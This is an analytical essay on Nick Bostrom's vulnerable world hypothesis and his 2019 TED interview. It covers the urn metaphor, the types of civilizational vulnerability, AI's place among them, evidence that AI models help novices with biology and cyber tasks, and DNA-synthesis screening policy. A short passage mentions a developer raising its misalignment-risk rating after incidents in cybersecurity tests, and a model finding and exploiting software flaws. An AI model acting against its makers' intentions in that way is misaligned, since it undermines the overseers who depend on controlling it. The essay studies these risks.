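# Nick Bostrom's TED2019 Interview on How Civilization Could Destroy Itself

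## The interview and the hypothesis behind it

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if people keep inventing things, they will eventually invent something that wrecks civilization, unless the world first becomes far better at stopping dangerous individuals and at making states cooperate. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in a 2018 working paper and explained it to a wider public on 17 April 2019, when Chris Anderson interviewed him on stage at the TED conference in Vancouver.

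Anderson, a former journalist and publisher, had run TED since 2002. Bostrom was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity until it closed in 2024. Anderson introduced him through two earlier ideas, that everyone may be living in a computer simulation and that artificial general intelligence could go badly wrong. The second is the subject of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the World Science Festival, Bostrom still works on AI and on what he calls macrostrategy, the study of humanity's long-term prospects.

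When Anderson said on stage that Bostrom was about to publish the paper, a draft had already been circulating for months. Xiaohu Zhu had translated version 3.15 into Chinese as *弱势世界假设* (2018), and bloggers were arguing about the draft. The journal *Global Policy* published the finished article, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in November 2019, and its acknowledgements include a Chris Anderson, presumably the interviewer. TED's recording, *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), followed on 19 December and runs for 21 minutes and 9 seconds. TED's notes on the session, *Possibility* (2019), also list a talk by the thriller writer Rob Reid on mass murder by synthetic biology.

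### The urn of inventions

In the conversation with Anderson, as in the article, Bostrom's argument starts from the image of a large urn full of balls, each representing a possible idea, discovery or invention. Humans create by pulling balls out. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. When Anderson restated the idea as inevitable destruction, Bostrom corrected him, saying that destruction follows unless the world leaves its present condition.

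Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include ideologies, scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as well as machines. He grants that the drawing has gone very well up to now. The human population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. Other people's inventions have ended some societies, as European ships and weapons did in the Americas and Australia, but he finds no clear case of a civilization destroyed by its own inventions. He worries because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." He told Anderson that humanity's strategy is to hope that the urn holds no black ball.

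Bostrom attributes the good record to luck, since nobody was being especially careful. That goes a little further than the record supports, because if the urn never held a black ball, nobody needed luck. He can fairly say that nobody knew beforehand whether it did. The physicists of the 1930s could not tell how hard a nuclear bomb would be to build until they had done the physics.

### The definition, piece by piece

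Bostrom's hypothesis is that if people continue to develop technology, "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" that will make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...".

Bostrom used that last phrase once on stage and never explained it, though most of the argument depends on it. It is his name for today's world order, which he says has three features. The first is limited preventive policing. No state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The second is limited global governance. States have no dependable way to solve their common problems, least of all when vital security interests are at stake. The third is a wide range of motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest,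 and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would help to destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers anarchy "at the bottom". His example is murder, which still happens even though states try to prevent it. Murderers using today's tools kill people a few at a time, but with much more destructive tools they could destroy whole cities.

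Bostrom says that how far the world must move to have "sufficiently" left this condition depends on the particular danger. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis somewhat harder to refute. If the world survived a frightening invention, a defender could always reply that it must have left the condition sufficiently.

Bostrom did explain the apocalyptic residual to the audience, saying that in any population of a million people, some would choose to use a city-destroying power. In the article he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no threat of punishment would deter them. With about 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would be more than 7,700 people. He has no survey or count to support the figure. He argues that human character varies so widely that for any action, however self-defeating, someone will be willing to take it. This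 is hard to dispute as a point about motives, but whether those people could carry out their plans depends on the weapon.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Bostrom notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

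On stage the figure became "a billion dead". Fifteen per cent of humanity in 2019 was nearly 1.2 billion people, so this was rounding rather than a different standard. However, the condition that the slump must last a decade was left out.

The threshold is lower than the language around it suggests. Anderson talked of a "death ball" and asked whether humanity was doomed, and Bostrom defines a black ball as something that "destroys" a civilization. Yet a disaster at the threshold would leave 85 per cent of people alive. Bostrom chose this threshold deliberately. He describes a stricter version of the hypothesis, which requires human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but sets it aside because he wants to know when the harm becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance or a world government. Harm well short of extinction would do that. Evidence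 for the hypothesis is therefore not automatically evidence that extinction is likely.

### What Bostrom claims, and the number he did not give

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable "to be at all confident that VWH is false". He also says it does not mean civilization is doomed, because its definition includes a way out. He spends most of the article sorting possible black balls into four types and considering what could protect the world against them.

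The economist Robin Hanson acknowledged this restraint in a November 2018 blog post on the draft, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, but he was uneasy that many people in the technology world were making a related claim, that small groups could do more and more damage with germs, bombs and computers. Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed this. He quoted Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. This is decent evidence against a gradual increase in vulnerability, but weaker evidence against a black ball that arrives in a single discovery, since a chart of past weapons would not predict one.

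When Anderson asked whether this is a vulnerable world, Bostrom said it was hard to say. There might well be black balls in the urn, and also some golden ones that protect against them, but he did not know in which order they would come out. Near the end, Anderson asked more bluntly how likely it is that "we're doomed". Bostrom joked that everyone is doomed individually anyway, by ageing, then said the probability depends on who "we" are and how much destruction counts. He gave no figure, but described himself as "a frightened optimist".

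Those reasons justify being careful with a number, but not withholding one altogether. The article had already defined devastation, and naming a year would have removed most of the remaining vagueness. The missing number matters because Bostrom writes that the hypothesis strengthens the case for surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to its probability.

### Is the future already settled?

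Anderson also objected to the urn metaphor on philosophical grounds. The black ball is either in the urn or not, which seems to imply that the future is "essentially settled". He wanted to believe that decisions made today determine which balls come out.

Bostrom replied that if people just keep inventing, they will eventually pull out all the balls. He called this a weak form of technological determinism and said it was quite plausible, since nobody is likely to find a society that uses both flint axes and jet planes. He described a technology as a set of affordances, meaning things it enables people to do, and said that people choose how to use it. His argument assumes only that, among millions of people, a few will choose badly.

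This answers part of the complaint. Bostrom thinks the contents of the urn are fixed, but that people could still change the outcome by changing the world order before the black ball appears. His examples of axes and planes support less than he wants, though, because they show that inventions come in a certain order, but not that every possible invention will be made. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) thinks it almost obvious that most technologies will never be discovered, by any amount of intelligence or computing power, because the number of possible arrangements of matter and information is exponentially large.

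If Nielsen is right, the claim that the urn contains a black ball is separate from the claim that somebody will draw it. Bostrom introduces his hypothesis with the first claim, but the exact definition requires the second. He could answer that a weapon simple enough for anyone to use is probably simple enough to discover. That may be so, although even a short recipe can take a great deal of science to discover.

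### How well the urn fits

Disaster seems inevitable because any risk per draw, however small, makes it almost certain if the drawing never stops. Suppose, for illustration, that each new ball has one chance in a thousand of being black. The chance of having drawn no black ball after *n* draws is then 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent after a thousand draws and under 1 per cent after five thousand.

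Suppose instead that each invention makes the world slightly safer, so that the risk shrinks by a tenth of one per cent with every draw. The chance of never drawing a black ball then levels off at about 37 per cent. The long-run odds therefore depend heavily on whether the risk per invention holds steady or falls. The plain urn cannot represent a falling risk of this kind, because drawing one ball does not change the others. A reader made a similar point in an online discussion of the draft, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, and proposed that white balls can lighten the colour of those still inside. The reader's example was a century of medical advances, which has lowered the risk of a man-made pandemic.

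Bostrom says the urn metaphor has important limitations, and he suggests changes to it. The balls could have textures partly correlated with their colours, so that a hand could get a clue to a ball's colour before drawing it. Strings could join some balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. The urn should be a long tube, since some inventions have to come before others. He also replaces the one careful hand with "a throng of scuffling prospectors".

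The most important detail in the urn metaphor is the texture of the balls, which gives researchers clues about whether a discovery is dangerous before they make it. On stage Bostrom said that people lack the ability to foresee where basic discoveries will lead. If that were entirely true, nobody could identify dangerous research in order to slow it down, as he recommends in the article. That advice is also harder to carry out when many researchers work independently, because one may avoid a suspicious line of research and another may pursue it.

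Nielsen raises a more basic problem that no repair of this kind solves, which is that a ball's colour depends on the world it is drawn into and is not a property of the ball itself. Whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire brigades, fire-retardant materials and building laws.

Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin coat of oxide. Nobody there has seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers flames. Then chemists learn to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium catches fire and burns hot enough to break oxygen out of the carbon dioxide, so the fire spreads across the sand. Lighting a fire, a useful skill on Earth, would be a black ball on this planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example does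 not need much more.

He concludes that the hypothesis is about whole collections of technologies and the institutions around them. Bostrom's exact wording allows this reading, since it refers to "a set of capabilities", but his urn metaphor misleadingly suggests single inventions.

Nielsen also gives the opposite view a name, the Friendly World Hypothesis. The view is roughly that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own extinction nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition continues. Nielsen prefers to treat this and Bostrom's claim as positions with a continuum between them, not as strict negations of each other. The gap between them is large, because Nielsen writes of civilization being extinguished, while Bostrom's threshold is 15 per cent of people dead.

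Bostrom thinks many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly world without argument, as the "incumbent position", and he says he did so himself for most of his life. The assumption was sensible when even medium-scale destruction was very hard to bring about, but he thinks the last hundred years of science should have shaken it.

Bostrom's own threshold supports a better argument for the friendly world than its proponents usually give. No invention has yet caused a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity, and such a disaster would have left plenty of people to record it. Never having gone extinct is weak evidence of safety by comparison, since only survivors can observe it. The absence of such disasters is real evidence about the inventions so far, but much weaker evidence about more powerful ones.

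## The kinds of dangerous invention and AI's place among them

Bostrom has no real black ball to study, so he argues from imagined ones. He usually takes a real episode from the last hundred years and changes one fact of nature. He explained three of his four types of black ball to Anderson.

### Type-1: easy nukes

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example begins on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened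 if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. On stage he replaced this imaginary recipe with another, baking sand in a microwave oven.

In this alternative history, Szilard cannot keep the secret. Few colleagues will stop publishing unless he explains his worry, and explaining it spreads the idea. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the dismissed physicists would try to guess why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but only with informants, constant raids and perhaps executions on the spot. Many cities would still be lost. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order collapse.

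Nielsen makes the example less fanciful by pointing out that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Energy is therefore not what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

In a world of eight billion people, Bostrom's figure of one in a million gives about 8,000 attackers. To reach his threshold for devastation, they would have to kill 1.2 billion people, an average of 150,000 each, counting failed attempts as zero. The average is the same for any world population, because the number of attackers and the number of deaths required both grow in proportion to it. Hiroshima's death toll by the end of 1945 was close to that average, at a usual estimate of 140,000. A bomb that destroys a large city would exceed that average even if many attempts failed, while guns and ordinary explosives would kill far fewer people per attacker.

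The result depends heavily on Bostrom's guess about motives. If only one person in a hundred million were willing to attack, there would be 80 attackers, and each would have to kill 15 million people to reach the threshold. City-destroying bombs would probably fall short, but a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release would not.

Bostrom describes a trade-off between how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If anyone could make a thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would certainly be vulnerable. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda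 both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

He probably underrates how much the need for a year of teamwork protects us. His one in a million refers to individuals, and five of them would have to find each other, stay together and avoid the police. Aum Shinrikyo shows that such groups can form, but there must be far fewer of them than the 1,600 teams that 8,000 people could make up.

Anderson objected that if huge nuclear reactions were easy to set off, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. Bostrom replied that some things are easy to do on purpose but do not happen by chance. His example was a stack of ten blocks, which anyone can build but which is not found in nature.

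Nielsen gives a fuller version of this reply using Ice-9, a fictional form of ice that turns any water it touches into more of itself. He does not think Ice-9 is likely, but it could be possible even though it has never formed by accident. Water molecules can be arranged in an exponentially large number of ways, and billions of years of random motion have tried only a minute fraction of them. Somebody who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous arrangements. Nielsen argues that new weapons generally come from this kind of directed search, so their absence from nature is poor evidence that they cannot exist.

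Anderson's objection does apply to anything that nature does often. Lava and lightning have been heating sand for billions of years, so the microwave is the weaker of Bostrom's two recipes. A particular arrangement of glass, metal and a battery is more like his stack of ten blocks, which a person can easily build but nature is unlikely to produce.

### Type-2a: a safe first strike

Bostrom's other types do not depend on people with unusual motives. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. He told Anderson that nuclear weapons came very close to this. The world spent more than ten trillion dollars on them, and the American and Soviet arsenals peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986, although hardly anyone thought this was a good idea.

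By the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Submarines were especially useful because an attacker could not expect to find them all. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, nuclear weapons are easier to destroy and missile launches are hard to detect. In that world, whoever struck first would escape relatively unharmed.

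Suppose a country would lose 100 units if it were attacked and 10 if it attacked first. A leader who thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the enemy is about to attack expects to lose less by striking than by waiting. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives both sides another reason to expect an attack. Secure retaliation removes the temptation by raising the losses from attacking first to about 100.

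People disagree about how close the real Cold War came to disaster. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and one in two, but the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the risk was always very low. Bostrom also quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew where they all were. If the commander was right, the United States may have been closer to being able to launch a safe first strike than most strategists believed, yet it did not attack.

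This exposes a gap in the typology. Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability as one that makes devastation extremely likely, but Type-2a requires only that powerful actors have the ability and the incentive to cause it. A world could therefore have a Type-2a vulnerability and still have a fair chance of surviving. To support the full hypothesis, Bostrom would also have to show that the incentives are strong enough to overcome fear, conscience and caution in the few people who decide.

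### Type-2b: worse global warming

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do a little harm, though no single actor can do much. Bostrom's example is climate change with a higher climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that a given quantity of greenhouse gas produces. He imagines a rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius by 2100 instead of 3 to 4.5. Fossil fuels could also have been more plentiful, or renewable energy much harder to develop.

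Anderson thought people would have acted if they had seen ten degrees coming. "We're stupid, but we're not maybe that stupid," he said, then added that maybe we are. Bostrom said he wouldn't bet on it.

Anderson can point to the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. This suggests that governments can act on a clear danger when substitutes exist. Bostrom can point to efforts to cut carbon emissions, which had achieved little worldwide when he wrote. Anderson also assumes that people see the danger in time. Bostrom's best answer to him is a variation he did not mention on stage, in which greenhouse gases build up for a long time without much visible effect and temperatures then shoot up.

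The stable-Earth objection is much stronger here than it was against easy nukes, and Bostrom concedes this in a note. Carbon dioxide reached about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, compared with about 410 when he was writing. If the climate were as sensitive as he imagines, complex life would presumably have struggled to evolve. He suggests a more realistic case in which industry needed far more chlorofluorocarbons, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, and their effect on the climate came late. Nature does not produce them in significant quantities, so the Earth's long history would not have been evidence that they were safe.

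### Type-0: surprising strangelets

Bostrom left one type out of the interview, the Type-0 vulnerability. This is a technology with a hidden risk, and by default the people who discover it unintentionally devastate civilization.

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His superior, Robert Oppenheimer, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 1945, confirmed this. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake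 was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the Trinity one.

The comparison shows why a very small calculated risk may not be reassuring. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster when the calculation is flawed is one in a thousand. The true risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

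The atmosphere example is not a pure Type-0 case. If the scientists had found a 1 per cent risk of ignition, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom counts that as Type-2a, because the rivalry would have led them to take the risk. In a Type-0 case, the people in charge would have proceeded even with perfect coordination, because they misjudged the risk. His cleaner example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly creates strangelets, hypothetical particles that convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind. Analysis gives this a negligible chance, though the analysis could be wrong.

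### Where AI fits

On stage, Bostrom said very little about AI as a black ball. He put artificial general intelligence at the end of a list of technologies that might make destruction easy, after synthetic biology, geoengineering, swarms of mosquito-sized killer drones and nanotechnology. In the article, however, he names AI as a possible source of Type-2a black balls, and in a note he gives a race to build superintelligence as a real-world example. Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to approach the hypothesis mainly through superintelligence, and the typology supports this view, because AI does not fit into any single type.

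Using AI to attack others comes closest to Type-1. The fit is imperfect because a chatbot could help someone make or use a weapon that can kill a million people, but is not such a weapon itself. The black ball would therefore be a combination of AI, laboratory equipment and published science. Companies can also refuse dangerous requests to the models they run, whereas nobody could control the use of glass and batteries in this way.

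Bostrom assigns the race between developers to Type-2a. A leading laboratory might see a 10 per cent chance of disaster in launching its system now, but believe that a less careful rival would otherwise launch first with a 30 per cent chance. Launching would then look safer, even if another year of work by both could cut the risk to 2 per cent. This closely resembles the decision that the bomb scientists might have faced over a 1 per cent risk of ignition, but it differs from a nuclear first strike because the laboratory hopes to harm nobody. It also matters who is racing, because a government can restrain two companies in its own country, but no authority can reliably restrain two great powers.

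AI could also create a Type-2a danger without itself being the black ball. Bostrom notes that advances in sensors, data processing, AI and drones threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. A country that could find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons could safely strike first, as in his thought experiment.

Type-0 covers harm that nobody intended, but the risk must also be hidden, and AI developers openly discuss the risk of unintended harm from AI. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what its makers want) from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. A disaster would count as Type-0 only if developers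 had badly underestimated the danger and would have gone ahead even without competitors. If they had recognized the danger and continued because of competitors, it would be Type-2a.

The unintended case raises a further difficulty because Bostrom's typology has no separate category for something that is partly a tool and partly an actor. In the typology, people choose how to use a technology, but an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself also chooses actions along the way.

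### How much AI helps attackers now

Misuse is the easiest of the three cases to study, since researchers can compare people who have AI with people who do not. In biology, they have found that AI helps much more with planning than with hands-on work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biosecurity-related problems to solve on computers. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone were often more accurate than the novices using them.

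The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect on planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure as those using only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a less alarming result from a laboratory trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory, about half of them with access to leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the central set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. A later analysis that pooled all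 the tasks suggested that people with AI were about 1.4 times as successful, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI did get further through most of the individual steps.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial participants' conversations and notebooks and traced the novices' failures to the models' advice, which was often wrong and included mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. It also doesn't prove, as some readers thought, that novices fail because they lack practical skill that no chatbot can supply, though such skill may still matter.

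Newer models know more. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology knowledge, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, ran the test with some safeguards switched off and found no distinct jump over earlier models. Anthropic, in the same September document, judges that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It believes, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts whose skill limits the development of new ones.

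That distinction matters for Type-1. Help with known weapons increases the number of people who could attack, but Bostrom's five-person pathogen scenario also needs a weapon that can kill billions. The evaluations give good reason to think that more people are becoming able to attack, but much less reason to think that they could get such a weapon. None of the evaluations measures how many people would want to try.

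In computer security the change is faster and easier to see. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of task a model could complete on its own had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

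Cyberattacks meet the "easy" half of the Type-1 definition much better than the "destructive" half. Bostrom observes that hackers already attack for extortion, ideology and curiosity, some of the motives he expects among people who would destroy cities, but that their attacks do far less damage than nuclear weapons. Killing 150,000 people with software would be very hard. Economic devastation is more plausible, but it would require halving world output for over a decade, far more damage than any cyberattack has done.

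The same skills could make AI one of Bostrom's protective golden balls, since a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model could cause serious damage without safeguards and describes how related models have helped defenders secure critical software. The company therefore releases the model in two forms, a version with safeguards for the public and a less restricted one for vetted organizations.

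This gives defenders only a limited head start. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A software company can repair many flaws in that time, but protecting people against a new disease takes longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first authorization in Britain.

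## Limiting technology and changing people's motives

Bostrom's definition of the hypothesis leaves four ways to avoid devastation. People could restrict technology, change the range of human motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom told Anderson that restricting technology and changing motives have limited potential, and he relies mainly on policing and governance.

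### Halting technology or steering it

On stage, Bostrom said that a general halt to technological progress was neither feasible nor desirable. Because he defines technology broadly, a complete halt would mean stopping almost all invention everywhere. In the article, he adds that a successful halt would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation", because humanity would never achieve most of what it could have.

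Bostrom does accept narrow limits on technology. His favourite example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. He finds it hard to see how slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that, and would ideally like enrichment to become harder than it is now.

Since people usually cannot reverse technological progress, Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people eventually invent everything possible, because the order of invention still matters. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives five years before the defence against it, and each unprotected year carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The total risk is about 23 per cent. If researchers delay the danger by two years and bring the defence forward by two,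 only one unprotected year remains, and the risk falls to 5 per cent.

Scientists often say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that if a scientist's work could not change when a discovery is made, it would be a waste of time and money anyway. Even a month's delay could matter if every month without a defence is dangerous. But delaying a technology fails as a strategy if the defence never comes, or if attack remains easier than defence however far technology advances.

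It is also unclear who would steer technological development. Bostrom addresses his advice to altruistic researchers, funders and regulators. Nielsen objects that this leaves the hardest part unsolved, because safety benefits everyone and markets therefore supply too little of it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they impose on others, perhaps including an "AI danger tax".

Governments have begun to steer some technology themselves. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health as saying that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". In October the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to defend against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity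 Lab* (2026) puts government funding and company commitments at up to £300 million.

However, many technologies are hard to classify as either dangerous or protective. Bostrom advises people to think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis, yet vaccine makers use synthetic DNA to start work as soon as somebody publishes a virus's genome.

### DNA printers and choke points

Anderson said he used to agree that restriction was hopeless, but the results of "move fast and break things" had given him doubts. He did not want to rush into a world with a DNA printer in every home and high school lab. DNA printers, also called benchtop synthesizers, make DNA from a sequence supplied on a computer. Bostrom answered that one nation holding back doesn't really help. Anderson replied that the world had survived the nuclear threat through arms treaties.

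Treaties have a mixed record. In his article, Bostrom partly credits them with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Inspectors can look for reactors and enrichment plants, while a biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

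Bostrom nevertheless told Anderson that he totally agreed strict rules would be desirable. Instead of owning DNA synthesizers, laboratories could send a digital blueprint to one of "four or five places in the world" and get the DNA back, which would give the authorities a finite set of "choke points" if they ever needed them. When Anderson suggested that somebody, perhaps North Korea, would make the dangerous discovery anyway, Bostrom said that seemed plausible under current conditions.

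Governments have not adopted this design. They have left synthesis spread across many companies and laboratories and focused on screening, in which the seller checks the customer's identity and compares the order with known dangerous sequences. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies began screening voluntarily, and the rules then expanded in response to a series of events.

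The United States tightened those rules on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes verification as the main change, since suppliers have until now mostly vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems.

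The rule for benchtop DNA synthesizers comes closest to what Bostrom wanted. Apart from limited offline use, new machines may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorized. Laboratories can therefore keep their synthesizers, and control shifts from the place where the DNA is made to the software that approves the order.

The policy still has large gaps. It exempts privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, collects objections from several American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that people could get around the length threshold with shorter pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers only new machines, though many older ones remain in use, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to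 verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part.

Congress could close the largest gap, and NTI wants it to do so by merging two pending bills into a law covering every supplier. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes one proposal, by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, to require screening by all companies selling to American customers. In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for compulsory screening in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers have a commercial reason to support such a law, because firms that screen carefully now compete with firms that save money by not doing so.

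The UK government has published guidance for buyers and sellers, *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, but in August 2026 ministers were still considering whether to require screening by law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of the Biotech Act. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* finds that screening in Europe is uneven and compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU funding, and compulsory regulation. The new American policy is a version of the funding option.

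Anderson's hope for a treaty has not come true, but a treaty may be less necessary than he and Bostrom assumed. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to sell to Americans. This would work only with companies that want American customers.

Even supporters of screening do not expect complete coverage. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a target of more than 80 per cent of companies screening orders and customers by 2030. That could still leave up to a fifth not screening, and another goal is to keep would-be attackers from finding out which companies those are. Meeting both goals would reduce the risk from any one attacker, but it would fall far short of the near-perfect reliability that Bostrom thinks a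 true black ball would demand. It would also do nothing about a weapon made from common materials, such as the "easy nukes" he imagines.

### Slowing AI

Advanced AI is harder to restrict narrowly, because the same model can design a vaccine, write software and help an attacker. But more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 that asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

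Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a complete pause, as Bostrom does for technology in general.

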